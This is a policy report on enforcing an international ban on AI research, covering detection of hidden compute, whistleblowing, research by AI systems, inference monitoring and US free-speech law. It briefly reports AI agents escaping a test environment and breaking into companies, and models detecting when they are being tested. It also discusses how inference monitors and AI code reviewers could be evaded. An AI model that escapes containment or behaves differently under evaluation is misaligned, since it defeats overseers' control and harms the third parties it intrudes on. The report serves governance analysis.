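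Independent discovery can also take few resources. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 because it feared misuse, and two master's students built and published their own version the same year. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that copying a known result is much easier than having the original idea, so this case does not show that students could have invented GPT-2.

Researchers who change employers can spread methods without publishing them. They are not allowed to take code with them, but they remember which experiments worked. California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. To be effective, publication controls would therefore also have to limit what researchers tell new colleagues or where they may work.

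A rule that covered only papers would still let methods spread through open models. Anyone who downloads the weights can see the model's design and distil the model into a smaller one, even if the developer has not described the training procedure. This helps explain why Scher found that others caught up quickly at a time when several leading companies were already secretive.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, a six-month lead means having about three times as much effective compute. Some of that lead comes from better access to chips, so on this estimate American companies' secret methods reduce the compute they need by less than a factor of three compared with their nearest Chinese competitor. If efficiency improves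 threefold a year, keeping those methods from the competitor permanently would delay it by less than a year. The true advantage could be larger, because distillation from American models may have helped Chinese companies keep up.

The estimate covers competitors with many chips and skilled researchers. Published methods probably save much more work for a university group, a small company or a government starting a secret project. Controlling publication would slow these groups most, which could make a compute limit easier to enforce against small violators.

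Controlling publication would slow the largest laboratories less than their smaller competitors. The largest laboratories have enough staff and chips to test many ideas themselves, and they made much of their recent progress while already withholding results from one another. A legal ban would newly restrict only the results they still publish and those they get from universities. If it also cut off the open models and papers that smaller competitors depend on, the largest laboratories could extend their lead while still getting closer each year to dangerous capabilities under the compute cap.

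## Could a ban on research that needs few chips be enforced?

Governments could probably stop most open research into more efficient AI and deter most companies from doing it secretly, but they would be much less likely to find a small research programme hidden by another government. A large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity, but a small experiment looks like ordinary computing, and working out a method on paper needs no chips at all. Governments would therefore have to enforce the ban mostly by monitoring people rather than chips.

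### What inspectors could see from outside

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The clearest sign is the cooling equipment. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

| Cluster | Power | Outward signs | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
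|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or chiller plant too large for an ordinary building of that size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months |
| 16 H100s | 16 kW | Uses about as much power as 16 homes | 2 years |

The times assume the same chip speed as MIRI's draft. Electricity records don't help much with the smaller clusters, because millions of commercial customers each use about as much power as 100 H100s. Sales records are more useful. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. A government might still be able to hide a cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

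Much efficiency research would fall at the bottom of this table or below it. About half the methods in Barnett's catalogue took no more than eight H100s to develop, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the ban but concedes that no law can prevent AI scientists from thinking.

Research does leave other traces. Researchers write down ideas, keep code and discuss results with colleagues, so searching their offices and computers could uncover a prohibited project. But investigators would first need a reason to search those particular people.

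### What Article IX would require

Under Article IX of the November draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would create an agency, or empower an existing one, to enforce the research ban. The agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work comes close to restricted topics, explain the rules to them, and punish violations.

Penalties must be proportionate but severe enough to deter violations, which is difficult if violators are unlikely to be caught. For example, if a company expected to be caught one time in 20, a fine would have to exceed 20 times its profit from the violation to deter it. Scher thinks the penalties could include prison.

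The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Suppose an engineer working on a permitted medical model finds a way to train any model with a tenth of the compute. She would report it to the agency, which would try to keep it from spreading and inform the agreement's Research Controls division. The draft protects people who report violations, but it doesn't clearly protect her from punishment, so she might keep quiet. The technical body shares everything with the United States and China, so the channel could also give both governments a growing collection of the methods the agreement is supposed to suppress.

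For international checks, Article IX suggests three measures:

- American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct.
- The division would track where these people work.
- Auditors from the United States and China would work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers. In the earlier treaty, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IX* would take the auditors from the international agency instead.

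All three have some precedent. International inspectors may interview staff at chemical plants, for example, and every American nuclear power station has resident government inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI. However, an auditor at an AI company would have to understand what its code was for, whereas a nuclear inspector can observe a reactor.

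Article X adds protection for whistleblowers. They could report anonymously, secrecy agreements would not bind them, and member countries would offer them and their families asylum. Scher also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues warn that governments might see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

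Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. Suppose each member of a secret project had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 50 people would have a 64% chance of being exposed that year, but one with five people would have only a 10% chance. Research that needs few chips may also need few people, in which case whistleblowers would be least likely to expose the work that is hardest to detect in other ways.

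If a report seemed credible, member countries could request an inspection of the suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the United States and China had both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no member has ever requested one.

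### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Interviews and employment checks are practical only if the number of relevant people is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors listed for six models, which ranged from 168 for China's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They raised this figure to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail.

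This is a reasonable rough estimate, but the lists are from different years and probably include people who do not work on training methods. Scher (2025) put the number at only 1,000 or 2,000 in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared.

Scher and colleagues also report a common belief that a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI. As evidence, they cite an interview in which David Luan, who headed an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. His estimate is weak evidence about who could find a better training method with eight chips. Many more people could attempt that, including academics whom no company would put in charge of a large run.

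The draft's figure of 70,000 people at top AI conferences is closer to the group that matters for a research ban, but Scher and colleagues give no source for it. It may count some people more than once, and it leaves out capable researchers who don't attend. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of how many people could contribute to frontier development.

| Group | Estimated size | Innocent people flagged at a 1% error rate |
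|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | A few |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Tens or hundreds of thousands |

Suppose governments screened the 70,000 conference attendees every year and flagged 1% of the innocent people. That would produce 700 false leads a year. If 20 of the attendees were doing prohibited research and the screening caught 80% of them, it would flag 16. Only about one in 45 of the people flagged would be guilty.

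These rates are invented, and 1% is probably optimistic for a judgement based on interviews. Scher suggests also using lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

A second check with the same accuracy would reduce the false leads to seven and still catch about 13 of the 20 violators, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. But the mistakes probably would be related, since someone doing permitted work close to the boundary could look suspicious both times. Governments could avoid most false leads by screening only the 5,000 company staff, but would miss violators who work elsewhere.

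A police force could investigate 700 people a year, but the draft allows international inspectors at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Each government would therefore have to follow up most of the leads about its own researchers, which would do little to reassure a rival that suspected the government itself of breaking the ban.

All these figures assume that people do the research. They would be much less useful if AI systems did most of it.

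### Detecting a method when somebody uses it

Governments could also wait until someone uses a prohibited method in a large training run. Inspectors would already be checking permitted runs against the draft's list of approved methods, and an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

For example, a company might secretly develop a better optimiser on eight chips. To use it in a run of 10^23 FLOP, the company would have to show the code to inspectors. They would find that the optimiser was not on the approved list, refuse permission and ask where it came from. They could do this without having known about the experiments or interviewed anyone.

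The inspectors would also need proof that the company ran the code it had submitted. They could repeat parts of the computation and compare the results, but many of the tools for monitoring chips in this way still need development.

This check would work best for scale-dependent improvements, because anyone who wanted the full benefit would need a large cluster. It would be less effective against improvements in training data, since a company could submit approved code with a text collection it had improved by prohibited means. Scher says that methods for verifying which data a developer used are not yet ready. The check would also miss new ways of running existing models and all unmonitored training.

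Tests of finished models could catch some violations that the code review missed. Inspectors could investigate any model that performed much better than its training compute and approved methods would suggest. But predictions of performance are still unreliable, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a surprising score would not prove a violation.

### Stopping open research

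Open research is the easiest kind to stop, because it depends on publications, conferences, grants and university posts that anyone can see. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI agency could search it for signs of banned AI research. Governments can also stop funding research without banning it. In 2014 the United States paused federal funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, although researchers with other funding could legally continue.

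Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

Even so, the restrictions could make a compute cap last much longer. In an illustrative model where the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale is proportional to the square root of research effort, a cap that would otherwise last 4.2 years would last about 13 years if effort fell to 10% of its original level, and 42 years if it fell to 1%. The gain would be smaller if the people who continued the research were unusually talented.

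Sceptics point to the American export controls on cryptography. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes from them that a country can hardly stop research from spreading, particularly abroad, and that export controls on algorithms easily fail. A contributor to *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a discussion on the same site, distinguishes between making AI research illegal and ensuring that nobody, including intelligence agencies, does it. The cryptography rules made it illegal for a time to send strong encryption abroad, but people sent it anyway.

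The comparison with export rules on cryptography is a good reason to doubt that a ban could stop methods people already know from spreading. It is weaker evidence of how much new research a ban would prevent, because the export rules did not forbid research. AI researchers also benefit from large experiments, which cryptographers rarely need.

Criminal groups might still hire people to continue the work. MIRI replies that few people have the necessary knowledge, that their peers would pressure them not to help, and that governments would intervene as they do against terrorist recruitment. This argument is fairly convincing for groups that want to build a frontier model, which takes many skills and chips. It is less convincing for one person looking for a better algorithm at home, though they would probably make slow progress without colleagues or large experiments.

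### Paying researchers to do other work

A ban would put some highly skilled people out of work, and a foreign government might offer them jobs. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest combining penalties with incentives, as the United States and other countries did after the Soviet Union collapsed. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work and kept them in contact with foreign colleagues. A 1992 American law also offered visas to up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union.

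Paying 5,000 AI researchers an average of $500,000 a year would cost governments $2.5 billion annually, and paying 70,000 people $200,000 a year each would cost $14 billion. These salaries are illustrative. Many researchers would need no help because the draft still permits AI work in fields such as medicine and robotics.

Paying researchers is probably the least intrusive way to keep track of them, since they would have a reason to stay in touch with the agency. It would also help keep them from moving to countries that refuse to cooperate with monitoring, a risk that *The Closing Window* raises. But Scher and colleagues offer no evidence of how many Soviet scientists would have worked on weapons without the programme. Payments would have little effect on people who continued out of conviction, or on a government that secretly employed its own researchers.

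### Deterring companies

Companies are easier to deter than individuals because they have known offices, assets that courts can seize, and many employees who might report them. Scher proposes that high-risk companies keep records for inspectors and let an AI system scan their code and documents for prohibited work. At least five employees from different divisions could also regularly sign statements that their company was not doing such research. American law already requires chief executives to personally certify financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements.

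None of these measures alone would stop a determined company. Requiring signatures is easy but would do little against a competent violator, and employees might trick an AI reviewer into approving prohibited code. But together, the measures would make a secret project risky for the company and everyone involved. The commercial reward would also be small if the company couldn't use the new method in a large training run without showing it to inspectors.

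The greater difficulty would be telling a violation from ordinary work. A company that was allowed to make its chatbot cheaper to run might discover a better training method while doing so, and an auditor could not easily prove that the company had been looking for one. Deterrence would therefore work best where the rules were clear, as with the approved list for large runs.

### Detecting a secret state programme

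A government that wanted to cheat would control the domestic agency, the police and often the researchers' employer. It could supervise interviews with its scientists, who might be afraid to speak openly. The United States or China could also veto any inspection. *The Closing Window* adds that countries may refuse to let foreigners into classified programmes even if they are complying, so a refusal would not prove a violation.

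Foreign intelligence agencies would be the main safeguard against violations. They already help international inspectors, and satellite images and documents from member countries helped reveal Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice an AI project with many researchers and chips. But while enrichment requires a plant and nuclear material, they concede that a search for an alternative to deep learning might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and said it was unclear whether the proposed methods would work.

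The best reason to think a ban could be enforced is that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government might find it hard to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. This would make it easier to detect a project that needed dozens of well-known scientists, but would help less if a government used a handful of capable but obscure people, or scientists who already worked for its military.

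A secret state programme would still need chips to turn a new method into a powerful model. At the speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, in about four months. If secret research had made training 16 times more efficient, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a week.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. For now, a covert programme needs both skilled people and chips, so intelligence agencies could find it through either. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a covert programme would need only the chips.

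## What if AI systems do the research?

If AI systems could improve training methods with little human help, restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less, and any company could do this research on the chips it already uses to run models. Figures from the leading companies suggest that AI already contributes a good deal to this work, though people still direct it. Most of the proposed controls depend on knowing which models people run and what they use them for, which is very difficult to find out once a capable model is free to download.

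### From running models to improving them

MIRI's draft caps training but lets people keep running existing models. This makes sense as long as running a model doesn't help improve the next one. *The Closing Window* warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

Suppose a company under the cap uses copies of such a model to look for better training methods. The copies read earlier results, propose changes, write code for small experiments and analyse the outcomes. Because this labour is plentiful, the company can prepare each experiment more carefully, compare more ideas in advance and stop failing runs sooner, so it learns more from the same compute. It then trains a stronger model with the resulting methods, still within the cap, and copies of that model take over the research.

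According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If one copy needed eight H100s, a figure chosen for illustration, a data centre with 100,000 of them could run 12,500 copies continuously. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff. The copies might be much worse researchers than those people, and a shortage of chips for experiments could hold them back. But inspectors who treated all inference as harmless could miss research being done by thousands of copies.

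Small clusters matter too. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves undeclared has 16 H100s, with 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. That is just enough to run one of the largest open models, whose weights take up about one terabyte.

Scher and Thiergart favour slow connections between groups of chips to prevent secret training. Slow connections would not stop automated research, because a model doing research mostly produces text and code, which such connections can carry.

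A person who told a model to find a better optimiser would presumably break MIRI's research ban just as if she had looked for one herself. But the violation would be harder to detect, because interviews and whistleblowing rely on people who know about the research, and automation reduces their number. In the earlier example, replacing 45 of a secret project's 50 staff with AI would cut its yearly chance of exposure from 64% to 10%.

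### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI across the industry was starting to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he described the process as not yet fully autonomous. Most available figures come from the companies or from workers' own estimates.

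Studies of AI's ability to do research have had mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in AI's judgement and execution, but they studied only four attempts at autonomous research, too few to show how often AI fails.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures:

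- In a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR, respondents estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about four times.
- Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
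- Models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, but the measures all show change in the same direction. They also suggest that AI helps most where it can check results quickly. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, expect larger gains in making inference cheaper than in designing new model architectures. A compute cap would still allow small, quick experiments, so it would do little to stop the work that AI seems best at.

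### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". It takes more than fully automated research, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Their condition for it is

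*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so *r* is about 1. The factor *c* measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, and is about 6.5, based on data from Epoch AI. The factor *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% a point.

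If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, the index rises by about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). If each point makes research 15% more productive, those 7 points nearly triple the effective research effort. In the past, research effort had to triple each year to keep efficiency growing at that pace, which companies achieved by adding people and chips. Better AI would now supply that increase by itself. If the gain per point were higher than 15%, progress would accelerate, and if it were lower, progress would gradually slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

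Nobody has measured *e* directly. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the METR survey's range would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

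The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all training methods. If it did, and research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1. The requirement would then fall to between 7% and 8% a point, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also think that *e* has been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding help for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but these data don't rule out that it will soon be strong enough.

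Even a strong loop could stall. Suppose that two steps of a training process each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, but it can't fall below 50 until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call a short burst of progress like this a "growth spurt". Rapid gains might also stay confined to tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as programming and mathematics. And if the best methods need large training runs, a compute cap would weaken the loop by reducing *c*.

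In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

AI systems that do research could make a compute cap fail early even without a self-sustaining loop. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, a cap that would have lasted 4.2 years would last 2.1. A government therefore has reason to control AI-run research well before it is fully automated.

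### Controls on research by AI

| Control | What somebody has to observe | How open release weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that refuse such work | Whether each request is part of restricted research | Users can retrain the model to comply |
| Monitoring of inference | Every copy of a capable model, and what it is doing | Copies can run on undeclared chips |
| Approved models only | Which model each chip is running | Undeclared chips can run any model |
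| Limits on compute for internal research | How much inference a company uses for its own research | Outsiders can do the research on their own chips |
| Not training such models | What a model will be able to do before it exists | Useless once one such model is public |

Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They wrote in 2024 that this would probably be feasible for the models of the time with a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A model would have to recognise restricted research from the requests it received. Someone could ask for a faster optimiser for a medical model and then use it for a general one, or divide a project into steps that each looked harmless. A company could also give its own researchers a version that never refused, so inspectors would have to test the models its staff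 use as well as those it sells.

**Monitoring inference.** Another option is to monitor what models are doing for signs of AI research. Scher and Thiergart point out that this requires knowing about all copies of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This could work for the secret models of a few large companies, and those models matter most as long as they remain the strongest. But an AI company's engineers spend much of their day on ordinary programming, and monitors would have to distinguish this from efficiency research. Monitors would also see a lot of private and commercial information. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of software for monitoring AI workloads as "low".

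An agreement could allow chips to run only approved models. This would be less intrusive than reading people's requests, because inspectors could just check which model a chip was running. They would first need evidence that the approved models could not do useful research. Tests of a single copy might miss what thousands of copies could achieve together, or what one copy could do with much more time to reason. The models would also need retesting whenever somebody found a better way to run them.

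**Limits on internal research.** This idea is less developed. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend all their compute on outside customers, which would reduce internal research to almost nothing. A milder rule could limit the share of compute that a company's research agents use. OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests that companies can already measure something similar. But a customer could use a rented model for the same research, perhaps on the company's behalf. A fixed allowance would also support more research each year as models improved, just as a fixed compute cap allows more capability over time.

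One option is not to train models that can automate research. *The Closing Window* describes this as by far the least burdensome approach, mainly because nobody knows how to verify that a company has deleted a model. Training a frontier model creates many copies on different chips, and the developer could keep one on a few disks. Once a model that can automate research exists, other countries would want its developer monitored permanently.

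It is hard to know when to stop, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *The Closing Window* notes that the danger of automated research may also be less obvious than that of, for example, a model that can design weapons. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to train a model that can automate research. MIRI's draft would block most new models of this kind for some years by capping training at 10^24 FLOP, but it permits existing models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. The companies' own figures make this assumption less safe, since an agreement signed now would begin with models that already help with the research.

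### Openly released models

Anyone can copy the weights of an open model, retrain it and run it in secret. If a developer shared the weights with only a small group, governments might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly prove that they had. Barnett and colleagues list two technical remedies, both of which they rate "low" in readiness: models that users cannot retrain and models that run only on particular hardware. A ban on releasing the most capable models faces no technical obstacle, but a single country that refused to join could undo it for everyone.

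Some monitoring would still work if AI models were released openly. The owner of a small cluster could use a model that needs 16 H100s as one research assistant working around the clock, but running the equivalent of thousands of researchers would still take a large data centre, which inspectors could find. Open models would mainly help individuals and small secret programmes, which are also the hardest to detect under a research ban. They would help these groups more as models of a given ability became cheaper to run.

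### What AI company employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it. According to Willison, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the statement, the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with effects on the speed of progress that are hard to predict. They wanted the tools because industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

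The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. It proposes no limit on research by people or machines and commits no company to slow down. This probably made it easier to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

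The statement appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The dilemma in the title is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. The request for international tools is a sensible response to that problem, but governments would still have to agree on what to limit.

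### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei went further and called on companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. In his view, companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
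- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The September essay's summary of these steps contains no specific limit on automated research, and Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, added a legal "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that by full recursive self-improvement he means AI building its successor without human participation, not AI helping human developers.

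Under this proposal, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The rule would apply only to frontier companies. Embedded evaluators could check it fairly easily, because they would need to know only when training ended and what the staff then used the model for. The exemption would be harder to enforce, since safety research can also produce more efficient training methods.

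Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The waits would delay progress by at most these amounts unless the agency extended them, because the company's staff and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

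Amodei also prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. According to Diario TI, he proposes that regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he gives no figures. Such thresholds have an advantage over a compute cap because better algorithms do not weaken them. But a regulator can measure a model's capability only once the model is at least partly trained, and by then the model may already be able to do research.

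Some critics want a ban instead. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar calls for outlawing AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to do so. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he accepts that slowing down is more useful now than it was in 2023, when, he argues, models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. If he is right, Belrose's objection that safety research would stagnate during a pause is now much weaker.

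Others doubt that the companies will slow down. Outlook India notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its competitors were still investing heavily. A commercial motive is a reason to prefer binding rules and outside checks to promises, though it does not make the argument wrong. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the September essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer could still use a model for research while withholding it from the public.

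International agreement is the weakest part of the plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. A limit that applied only in the United States would still slow the companies now leading the field, but Chinese companies could use each new model for research from its first day.

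## Are research bans compatible with free speech and academic freedom?

Governments would have to enforce a research ban through their own laws, which courts could strike down. In the United States, a ban on running training experiments would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but a general ban on publishing or teaching training methods probably would not. European and Chinese law leave governments more room to impose such bans. Whether a ban is legal is a separate question from whether it is right.

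### Treaties and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and a treaty cannot remove that limit. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). An American court-martial in England, sitting without a jury, had convicted Clarice Covert of killing her husband, a US Air Force sergeant. An agreement with Britain allowed such trials, but the Supreme Court ruled for Covert. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the executive from the Constitution's restraints. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a majority applied this principle to speech when it struck down a ban on displaying signs critical of a foreign government near its embassy.

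An agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues would also leave the details of the ban to an international body. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not law enforceable in American courts unless Congress made them so. Congress or an American agency would therefore probably have to adopt each change to the list of prohibited research. Mark and Scher (2025) add in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency would need a new law authorizing it to act.

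### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance, and courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that the government could block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this standard if the government classifies AI research and tries to stop someone from publishing it.

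In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government won a court order blocking a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons information as "born classified," meaning classified from the moment it is created. The federal judge in Wisconsin reasoned that free speech means little if a publication could endanger life. Before an appeals court could rule, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

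No other court has to follow the Wisconsin decision, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether information can be secret from birth. The case also does little to support restricting AI research, because the government could point to hydrogen bombs that already existed. Mark and Scher concede that AI had caused no comparable destruction when they wrote in September 2025. The government could now cite the AI agents that broke into companies in July 2026, but that damage was not irreparable and did not result from publishing a training method.

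Licensing systems are prior restraints too, but courts accept them if they have enough safeguards. Officials need clear standards and must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. A system for approving papers on controlled research could meet these conditions if an American agency ran it, but probably not if an international body made the final decision and no American court could review it.

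### Content-based rules and national security

A law is content-based if it restricts speech because of its subject or message. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to such laws, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Content-neutral laws get "intermediate scrutiny", an easier test that requires only an important interest and allows less exact tailoring. Mark and Scher give the example of a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements, which is content-based, and a ban on televising any public service announcement after 10 p.m., which is content-neutral. A rule against publishing more efficient training methods would be content-based, because officials would have to read a paper to know whether the rule covered it.

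Few laws pass strict scrutiny, but national security sometimes justifies limits on speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The government had designated both as foreign terrorist organisations, and federal law prohibited giving them "material support", including training. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It accepted that even peaceful training could free resources for violence, and it did not require proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

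Mark and Scher find this case helpful because the harm was speculative, as many AI risks are. But the Court emphasised that the law applied only to speech coordinated with particular foreign groups and left people free to speak independently in support of them. It also declined to say that Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organisations. The decision remains binding and could justify a law against helping a hidden foreign AI project, but it gives much less support to a ban on publishing papers.

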